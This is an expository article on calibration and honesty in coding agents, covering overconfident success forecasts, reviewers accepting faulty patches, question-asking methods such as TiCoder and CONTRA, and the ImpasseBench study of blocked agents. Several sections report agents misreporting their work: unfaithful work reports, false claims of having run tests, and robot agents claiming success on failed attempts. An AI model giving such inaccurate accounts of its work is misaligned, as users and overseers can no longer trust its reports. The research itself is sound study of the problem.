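Researchers have more often asked agents how likely a piece of work is to be correct than whether the evidence is enough to tell. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models for this estimate before, during and after 100 coding tasks. When the models reviewed finished patches, they predicted success 2 to 3.5 times as often as it occurred, and they could barely tell good patches from bad ones.

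### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The 100 tasks were a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI audited. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all of them, and 35%, 22% and 27% of their patches, respectively, passed the benchmark's tests. Other agents running the same model estimated the probability of success on a scale from 0 to 100. One saw only the task and the original code. Another reviewed the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth did the same with instructions to search for bugs first. All four could read files and search the code's history but could not run anything.

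| Model | Forecast | Mean forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (35% succeeded) | before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | review of the patch | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | review, searching for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini (22% succeeded) | before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | review of the patch | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
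| | review, searching for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude (27% succeeded) | before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | review of the patch | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | review, searching for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Expected calibration error measures how far forecasts of success differ from actual success rates. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, researchers sort the forecasts into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of those attempts that succeeded. The error is the average gap across the bands, weighted by the number of forecasts in each.

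The AUROC measures discrimination. GPT's 35 good patches and 65 bad ones form 2,275 pairs of one good and one bad patch. An AUROC of 0.58 means that the reviewer gave the good patch the higher forecast in 58% of these pairs, counting ties as half. Like the uniform model in the shipping example, a reviewer that gave every patch 35% would have perfect calibration but an AUROC of only 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both qualities, and all nine sets of forecasts in the table scored worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed patches were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 30%.

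Some of the failed patches may have been correct, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, often because the tests are too strict. Marking correct patches as failures would lower the AUROCs and exaggerate the overconfidence. But even if 30 of each model's failed patches were correct, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the reviewers' average forecasts.

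For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than reviews of the finished patch. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after for GPT, and 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after for Claude. No single difference is significant, and if the two kinds of forecast were equally good, the early one would come out ahead for all three models by chance about one time in eight. More tellingly, the models did not do clearly better when they could see the patch.

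Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The early forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the programmer would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw a patch whose logic looked sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

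Forecasts of success fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate, but its reviews of the finished patches averaged 61%. The drop did not help predict failure, since Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Over the same period, GPT's calibration error shrank from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its forecasts became more realistic on average but no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Only Gemini improved at this, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

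### Asking reviewers to look for bugs

The instruction to search for bugs lowered all three models' estimates of success. One patch that failed was meant to make the search function of OpenLibrary, a library catalogue, return an additional identifier. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that the change matched the neighbouring code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer searching for bugs read further, found that the function that builds the response left out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

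A reviewer whose forecasts are much too high can reduce its calibration error by lowering its forecast for every patch, without finding more faults. GPT did this, lowering its forecasts by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these two found some real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. The more thorough reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

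For GPT, rescaling reduced calibration error more than the new instruction to search for bugs. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts each stated probability into one that matches known results. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the instruction reduced it only to 0.30. Unlike the instruction, rescaling needs tasks with known outcomes. It also leaves the patches in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC. Because GPT's forecasts were so uninformative, the fitted curve must be nearly flat and give most patches a probability close to 35%.

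*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit on two sets of programming problems. Rescaling greatly improved the models' Brier scores, but the rescaled forecasts were hardly better than predicting the benchmark's overall pass rate for every problem. Rescaling helps more when the original forecasts rank the tasks well, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found for agents whose stated confidence was also too high.

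Asking several models for a forecast did not prevent errors. Before the work began, all three of Kaddour's models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Newer models and reviewers that can run code

Models released since then still accept many faulty patches. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge 8,743 patches by reading them. The patches came from 35 agents working on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 66%. Sol was stricter overall and also rejected more of the patches that had passed, 22% compared with Gemini's 10%.

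Li also found that all three judges accepted failed patches from capable agents more often than those from weak ones, even among patches for the same issue. The gap between the better and worse halves of the agents was 21 to 26 percentage points. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that better agents make more convincing mistakes. If so, reviewers would have to improve as agents do to catch the same share of failed patches.

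Letting reviewers run code helps less than one might expect. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, along with a working copy of the code in which they could write and run their own tests. Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests from SWE-ABS, followed by a recheck of each label, classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The models accepted these shares of the wrong ones:

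| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

The reviewers rejected only two to seven of the 35 correct patches. If one in six submitted patches were wrong, a review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted. The reviewers could test as much as they liked, but the median review included only one or two test runs.

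These acceptance rates may be unfair to the reviewers. Shen and colleagues used a model to compare each failing test with the original issue. The model classified the tested behavior as not required by the issue in 32 of the 55 cases, and found a clear requirement in only six. Accepting a patch may have been reasonable where nobody had stated the requirement. Without those 32 patches, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps.

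Opus also appeared to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed decisive, and 46% in the other reviews. The patches in the first group may have been harder to judge, but a model that has memorized a fix can also be confident in a patch without having checked anything.

Agents that control robots can observe the outcome of their work, but they also overestimate their success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to handle objects, then use camera images, contact readings and the robot's state to judge whether they succeeded. Astra claimed success on three of its 20 failed attempts, and two setups using Claude Opus did so on 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on such work and found that their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the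 work went on, as Kaddour's coding agents' forecasts did on average. But even at the end, the eight models overestimated how much of the task they had completed.

### The result and the check

Kaddour's reviewers could read a patch but not run tests, so they had no check to judge, and their forecasts measure confidence in the patch. In the earlier Bayes example, that confidence corresponds to the probability before testing, not to q, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Shen's reviewers could run tests, but they also judged the patch, and nobody asked them whether the tests were adequate.

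The shipping function shows the difference, depending on whether it uses ">=" or ">" and whether its tests include an order of exactly $50:

| | Adequate check (includes $50) | Inadequate check ($20, $80 and $120 only) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result** | The tests pass, and they support the report that the function works. | The tests pass. The report is true, but the tests do not settle the matter at $50. |
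| **Wrong result** | The $50 test fails, and the agent learns about the bug. | The tests pass, and the report is false. |

An accuracy-based score compares the agent's confidence with the result, so it doesn't measure whether the evidence justified that confidence. If the function is right and the agent reports 95% confidence, its Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025, whether or not it tested a $50 order. If it had skipped that order and reported "unverified, perhaps 60%", its score would be 0.4² = 0.16, which is far worse, although the report describes the evidence better. When the function is wrong, low confidence gets the same good score whether the agent saw the $50 test fail or just doubts everything it writes.

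Over many tasks, such a score penalizes an agent that is often confident and wrong, but not one that tests badly yet rarely makes mistakes, like the agent with the easier task in the Bayes example.

The agent cannot tell the two right-hand cells apart because the same three tests pass in both. But it can work out which column it is in by comparing its tests with the shop's rule. Evaluating that ability requires questions about the tests, such as the forecasts about mutants in the previous section.

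### Questions about the evidence

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked an agent something closer to this. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns or telling the agent which answer the user expects.

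They then ran it another 100 times after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship in the data. This has the same purpose as planting a fault in a program. If the agent still finds a relationship, its analysis could not have detected the absence of one. The agent answered with a strong yes on some shuffled datasets, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

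For five of the 11 datasets, the agent's average answer was clearly a yes and its answers differed clearly from those on shuffled data. The other six failed at least one of these checks, although a single run could produce a yes on any dataset. For a dataset about California schools, the average answer was 56, but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to count as a finding. A dataset about mortgages had a lower average, 54, but passed because its answers overlapped less with those on shuffled data.

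A supervising agent then read the code and conclusion of each run and estimated how many of 100 repetitions, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. The researchers compared its estimates with the actual runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists rank the runs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, so the estimates were less informative on the shuffled data, where there was nothing to find. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, even though some runs must be near the top of the range and others near the bottom.

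This question is about whether a conclusion is stable. A stable conclusion can still be false, because an agent can make the same mistake in every run. Even so, the question concerns the evidence more directly than a forecast of success does. The supervising agent judged by reading, while the shuffled runs tested the analysis itself. The study used only one model, and a newer one might estimate better.

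Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from agents' real work against the records of what the agents had done up to that point. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they showed. A claim that went beyond the records might still be true, so this measure, unlike an accuracy score, can count a correct result as a failure if it was reported on weak evidence.

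In one case, a user's database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code skipped every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to find such unfaithful claims in reports. It reached an F1 of about 80% with a simple request and 93% when guided by a list of typical discrepancies. A current model can therefore often tell that a claim exceeds the recorded evidence when asked to compare the two. But GPT-6 Astra was checking finished reports against complete records, which is probably easier than working out what a set of tests would miss.

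### Monitoring and control in broader tests

In Nelson and Narens's terms, an agent that recognizes a weak test but still reports success has a problem with control rather than monitoring, and better forecasts would not fix it.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on both abilities. It reports that models' monitoring is generally weak to moderate. Models can predict their own success better than chance, but the predictions do not reliably lead them to change strategy. The benchmarks it describes cover subjects such as unanswerable medical questions and the hidden aims of a conversation, and none requires a model to assess a test. The survey also cites a finding that, on a scale from 0 to 100, models gave one of just three values in over 75% of their answers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better. Kaddour's agents used the 0 to 100 scale, so their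 AUROCs may understate what the models could distinguish.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tests the link between monitoring and control with 524 questions in six areas. In five of the areas, the model answers and then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

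A model's delta is about zero if it withdraws answers at random or never withdraws any. Five of the 20 models, including four versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta, at 39 percentage points. The most accurate models often did not have the highest deltas. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for delta.

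Some of these figures are based on very few mistakes. In one area with 88 questions, Sonnet's delta was 93 points, but it answered 97.7% correctly, so only two answers were wrong. Without that area, its average would be about 26 points. A near-zero delta is also ambiguous, because a model that keeps every answer may have failed to detect its errors or may have detected them without changing its answers.

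The sixth area tests control before the model answers. The model can answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time and earned 91% of the possible credit. Cacioli interprets the high rate of direct answers as monitoring without regulation. But answering directly was probably a good policy for a model that strong, because a hint improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right without it is below about half.

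Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, measured monitoring and control separately. To test monitoring, they had nine models rate their chances of being right before solving each problem and again afterwards. The ratings predicted which answers were right, though only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all of the researchers' standards for both discrimination and calibration. To test control, they looked at how long the models reasoned, and found that the models did not consistently spend more effort on problems they were unsure about.

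The researchers then moved control outside the model, to a small program that used Sonnet's ratings to accept an answer or request another attempt. A further step chose among the attempts. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. The gain came from problems where Sonnet's first rating was low or middling. Where the rating was high, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. Part of the gain may come from trying again, because in a smaller experiment with 100 questions, retrying at random scored 45.7% and following the ratings scored 47.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark that tested 16 models, also concludes that external controls improve agents' safety more than better self-knowledge does.

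Sonnet's ratings varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 0.27, but typically by only 0.05 between attempts at the same problem. Because the ratings mostly indicated which problems were hard, Cao and colleagues hid them from the step that chose the final answer. If coding agents behave the same way, their confidence may help them decide which tasks need more testing, but it will seldom help them distinguish a correct program from a faulty one written for the same task.

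## Two programs that pass the same tests: finding the question to ask

An agent can find out that its tests leave a question open without estimating its own reliability. It writes several programs that pass every test, then searches for a distinguishing input, one on which the programs give different outputs. If it finds one, the tests do not settle what the program should do for that input. The agent can look for the answer in the specification or, if the specification doesn't cover the case, ask the user.

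### Ten median functions

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the agent writes three tests:

```
median([5]) == 5
median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
median([9, 2, 7, 4, 1]) == 4
```

All three lists have odd length, so the median is the middle number after sorting. The agent writes ten candidate programs, and all ten pass. It then runs them on other lists, which it can do without knowing the right outputs. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] has two middle numbers. Six candidates return their average, 2.5, and four return the lower one, 2. Both are established conventions, and Python's standard library has a function for each.

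Entropy measures how much the candidates disagree. If a share pᵢ of them gives output i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

Ten identical outputs have an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split has 0.47 bits, and an even split between two outputs has 1 bit. If each candidate is equally likely to be the one the user wants, the entropy is how much information the agent can expect from the user's answer. The agent should therefore ask first about the inputs with the highest entropy.

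The agent asks what the function should return for [1, 2, 3, 4], and the user chooses 2.5. The agent discards the four candidates that returned 2 and adds `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` to its tests. The six remaining candidates may still differ on another input, such as an empty list, so the agent can repeat the search.

The six-to-four majority shows only how often the model writes each version, so it is not evidence that 2.5 is right. The user might have wanted 2, for example because the result had to be a number from the list.

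People also make mistakes when they answer. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes a method for database queries that allows for this. Among inputs simple enough for a person to work out the right output, it looks for the one with the highest expected information. It then lowers the probability of the candidates that disagree with the person's answer instead of removing them. If the median user gives the right answer 90% of the time, the answer 2.5 raises the probability of the candidates that return 2.5 from 0.60 to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 0.93.

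### From solvers to language models

The idea comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Jha, Gulwani and colleagues built short programs without loops from a fixed set of components, such as addition and bitwise operations. Their method uses a solver, a tool that finds values satisfying logical constraints. The solver finds a program that fits the known examples, then looks for a second program that also fits them but gives a different output for some new input. An oracle supplies the correct output for that input, and the input and its correct output become another example. When the aim is to simplify deliberately obscure code, such as malware, the obscure program itself can be the oracle.

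Lecture slides by Seshia, one of the paper's authors, include the task of switching off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, so that 10110 becomes 10000. A program that keeps only the leftmost 1 would also turn 10110 into 10000. The two programs differ on 11010, where the first returns 11000 and the second returns 10000.

If the solver shows that no second program exists, it has proved that every program it could build from the components that fits the examples behaves the same way. All of those programs could still be wrong if the components cannot express the right function. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, point out that mainstream programming languages have no comparable engine for computing distinguishing inputs. Systems based on language models therefore try a limited number of programs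 and inputs, so they can miss a difference.

### ClarifyGPT: questions in words

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used disagreement among candidates to decide whether a language model should ask the user anything. Their system has four stages:

1. The model writes some inputs based on the request. A simple program produces many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
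2. The model writes several candidate programs, and the system runs them on all the inputs. If the outputs are identical, it returns one of the programs without asking anything.
3. If the outputs differ, the system groups the candidates by output and shows the model one program from each group. The model works out what is unclear in the request and writes questions about it.
4. The model writes a final program from the request and the user's answers.

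Given a request to sort a list, ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, which questions the user about every request, asked five questions, including which programming language the user preferred, although the request already contained a line of Python.

Mu and colleagues tried the system with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. It flagged 140 problems as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten participants answered the questions, with three assigned to each problem. The share of problems solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants could see the unit tests that would grade the programs, so they could infer the answers from the expected outputs. With a larger set of about 100 tests per problem, the share solved rose by a similar amount, from 51.5% to 60.2%.

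Much of the improvement depended on three worked examples in each prompt. Without them, GPT-4's average score across four benchmarks rose only from 68.0% to 68.6% when a model simulated the user.

### TiCoder: questions as tests

TiCoder, which Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced in 2022, asks the user about a concrete test. The model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and the system runs every test on every program. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the candidates:

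score = min(number passing, number failing) / max(number passing, number failing)

The test `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` would score 4/6, or 0.67. A test that every candidate passes scores 0, because the answer would not help choose between the candidates.

TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it is right. For example, given a request for a function that recognizes "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user wants exactly two sequences and says no, TiCoder removes every candidate program that accepts this text. If the user answers "undefined", for example to a test that takes the square root of −4, TiCoder removes nothing. At the end, it returns the remaining programs and the tests the user approved.

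Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had 15 programmers use three assistants, each on a different task. Every task came with five candidate programs, only one of them correct. Participants completed 40% of the tasks correctly with an assistant that only displayed the candidates. The other two assistants were versions of TiCoder, which asks the user about tests. Participants completed 84% correctly when they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and 64% when they had to supply the expected outputs, but the 64% was not significantly better than the 40%. They reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder, and the extra questions did not significantly change the time they took.

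One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some participants would also have approved a test with the answer 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder removes every correct candidate.

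They also tested TiCoder on a larger scale, using each problem's reference solution to answer yes or no. These are some of the results on MBPP:

| Model | Solved without questions | After one question | After five questions | At least one of 100 candidates correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% | 69.6% |

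The last column shows the most that any number of questions could achieve, because the answers only help TiCoder choose among programs the model has already written. The reference solution always answers the questions correctly, so real users would probably gain less. For the GPT models, most of the improvement came from the first question.

### Why agreement proves little

A valid distinguishing input proves that the tests do not decide between two behaviours, but not that either program is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that two patches may return different outputs that are both permissible, or may differ on an input that the requirements do not cover. Such a difference indicates where to look in the specification or what to ask.

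If all the candidates agree, they may all have misread the request in the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote ten programs for each of a set of MBPP problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the kind of defect, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the problems. On 23% to 55% of the problems, all ten behaved identically and failed the benchmark's tests.

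One of the original problems asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests expected the largest whole number. Although both readings are reasonable, comparing Claude's programs would never have prompted a question about which one the user meant, because they all used the same reading.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini. On the ambiguous problems, the share solved rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% the model solved with the original descriptions. On 23% of the problems, all its first programs gave the same wrong answer, so it never asked a question. In other cases, it asked about a difference between two programs that were both wrong. The dialogue ends only when all the programs give the same answer, so the remaining failures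 also ended with every program giving the same wrong answer.

When ten programs drawn from a model all match, the model might still write a different version a quarter of the time, since the exact 95% bound is 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 programs per problem, by the rule of three. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per problem. Even then, the bound would apply only to what the model is likely to write, which may not be what the user wants.

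### Making the candidates disagree

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) has a model create disagreement between candidate programs deliberately instead of relying on chance. The model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two programs that handle it differently and proposes an input on which their outputs should differ. The system runs both programs on that input and rejects the input if the outputs match.

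One open point for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere is how to handle a negative radius. With a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not distinguish them, because both return the same volume. The user picks one of the two results, and the system stores the open point, the input and the chosen result together. This record, which Mitsui calls a decision pin, then serves as a test and as an instruction for writing the final program. ClarifyGPT, by contrast, discards the distinguishing input once it has written its question.

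Ordinary tests often miss such gaps. Mitsui created 40 tasks, each with one deliberate gap and two reference programs that fill it differently. Three models wrote 600 test suites, and 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two programs. With the new method, Claude Sonnet 5 found an input that isolated the intended gap in 34 of the 40 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 36. The method still depends on the model to name the gap, so it misses any interpretation the model doesn't think of.

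### Differences that do not matter

Models readily name open points, but many of these are not worth asking about. When Mitsui had a model review the requests for ten of the tasks, all 30 reviews mentioned the deliberate gap, but a typical review listed seven points, and only 17% of the points concerned the gap.

Programs can also differ in ways that don't matter. Two median functions might both reject an empty list but report different kinds of error, so Mitsui's comparison treats all errors as equal. Other differences matter, but the specification already settles them, as the shop's rule does for a $50 order. The agent needs to ask only about cases that the specification doesn't settle, such as the $10 coupon.

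Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, turned these distinctions into a filter. The model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers, and a question must pass three checks:

- **Relevance:** The two answers must lead to different required behaviour.
- **Resolution:** The request must not already contain the answer. To reject a question on this ground, the model has to cite the text that settles it.
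- **Behaviour:** The model writes three programs for each answer, and the system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. On at least one input, two or more programs from each group must agree with each other, and the two groups must give different outputs. This prevents a slip in a single program from prompting a question.

After each reply, the model checks whether the remaining questions still need an answer.

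Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with ClarifyGPT on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 45% of CONTRA's questions asked for something that was missing from the request, compared with 17% of ClarifyGPT's. The behaviour check also removed some good questions. Without it, GPT-5-mini asked more unnecessary questions but also found more of the missing requirements.

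Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. For incomplete requests, 64.6% of GPT-5.5's programs were correct with CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT, and 62.5% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3%, 53.4% and 56.1%. These gains are far smaller than GPT-4's in 2023, though GPT-4's baseline did not allow it to ask anything. CONTRA's questions covered only 37% of the missing requirements with GPT-5.5 and 44% with Gemini.

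### Larger programs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, self-contained problems. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) makes the same criticism of ClarifyGPT and several later systems. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) lists scaling beyond benchmark problems as an open challenge for methods such as TiCoder. ClarifyGPT has to generate inputs and compare outputs, so it does not suit programs that process images or files, or that return no value.

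In a larger program, the open question may also be outside the function the agent is comparing. Ten versions of `shipping(total)` could return the same result for every total, because whether the coupon is subtracted first depends on the code that calls the function. To find the question, the agent would have to write different versions of the checkout and run each on an order with $55 of goods and a $10 coupon.

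Fang and colleagues also built a plugin that does something similar in whole code bases. It runs after Claude Code finishes a task. One model extracts the decisions the agent mentioned in its report, and another looks for decisions in the request and the changed code without reading the report. If the request leaves a choice open, the plugin writes an alternative version of the change and a test meant to distinguish the two. If the test passes on the agent's version and fails on the alternative, the choice affects behaviour.

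In a demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for the compression format Brotli to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent changed the library to tell websites that it accepts every compression format available on the user's system, including one called zstd. The plugin's test gave different results for this version and one that added only Brotli, so the developer could decide which behaviour to keep.

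The researchers tried the plugin on 40 changes from six Python projects. It listed 262 decisions, and 116 of them came only from the independent review. Each task changed just one function, so the trial does not show how well the plugin handles changes that span many files.

The computing cost can be low if the system compares only a few versions. In the Brotli demonstration, the coding cost $0.47, the list of decisions $0.17 and the test $0.06. The full CONTRA method needs six programs for every question that passes the first two checks. A faster version checks a question only when it is about to ask it. This reduced the number of checks by 66% to 96%, with little loss of quality for three of the four models. The greater burden may be on the developer's time, since the plugin listed more than six decisions per task, even for changes to a single function.

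## Agents that continue after learning they are blocked

An agent can compare programs or run self-tests only if its environment works. If a file is locked, a package is missing, or the machine has stopped responding, the agent may still be able to write a good repair, but it can't confirm that the repair works, however hard it tries. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, created such situations to see what agents do once they have evidence that they are blocked.

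### Twelve faults and the point of sufficient evidence

Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts with 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python code bases. The researchers then plant one of twelve faults in the agent's environment. The right response depends on what the agent can still do:

| Kind of fault | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The source files are read-only | Check for a way around it, then ask for outside help |
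| Blocked testing | 3 | The test files are unreadable | Save the useful edit and report it as unverified |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A command fails once | Try again |
| Mismatched task | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Report the mismatch |

Ten of the faults apply to every task, and the other two apply to 33 and 56 tasks. Eight models attempted every combination of task and fault, as well as the tasks without a fault, once with a tool for asking a person for help and once without. This produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. The models ranged from GPT-5.6 Sol to the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B.

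An agent finishes by calling a completion tool with a summary, a yes-or-no statement of whether the tests passed and, if they didn't, the reason. So every agent could deliver a patch and mark it as unverified, even without the extra tool.

For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues wrote a rule for what an agent must have observed before it has enough evidence that it is blocked. If the source files are locked, the agent must have an edit refused and also either see that another account owns the files or try to change the permissions and fail. If the agent loses its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs commands, the rule requires three failed calls in a row. The temporary version of this fault gives the same error twice and then clears, so after two errors the agent can't tell a short outage from a permanent one. A program then finds the first step at which the record of the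 run satisfies the rule.

### Able to edit but not to test

Three of the faults prevent testing but still allow the agent to make a useful repair. In one, the agent cannot read the test files. In another, damage to the installed Python packages stops the tests from running. In the third, the sandbox fails permanently after the agent has changed the source code. In all three cases, the agent should save its patch and answer "no" when asked whether the tests passed. If it has the extra tool, handing the task to a person is also correct.

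| Fault | Runs per setting | Right ending without the tool | Right ending with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files unreadable | 816 | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Python environment damaged | 448 | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 816 | 78.8% | 97.9% |

Agents were most likely to report that their work was unverified when the fault left them unable to run anything. If only the test files are unreadable, an agent can still run the program and write its own tests. Some agents may have done this and truthfully answered that their tests passed, while others may have claimed a check they never made. The 12.1% therefore can't be used to measure their honesty.

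Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two groups by auditing the agents' claims. Across all runs with a lasting fault or no fault, agents claimed 5,674 times that they had verified their work. The audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17, and left the rest unresolved, so the share of false claims could be anywhere between 0.3% and 99.35%. A supported claim means only that the agent ran a relevant check on its final code, and that check might not have caught a likely mistake.

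In other runs, the agent had not established what was wrong. An agent won't discover that it can't run the existing tests if it never tries. On average, 80% of runs with blocked testing met the rule for sufficient evidence, compared with 98.6% of runs with persistent barriers. For the two Qwen models, the figures were only 51% and 59%.

Models also missed the right ending for different reasons. Without the extra tool, Kimi K2.5 reached it in 12% of these runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. They ran out of steps in 40% and 34% of the runs, so many of their patches came with no final report. GPT-5.6 Sol never ran out of steps, but it marked its work as unverified only half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right ending most often, in 60% of runs.

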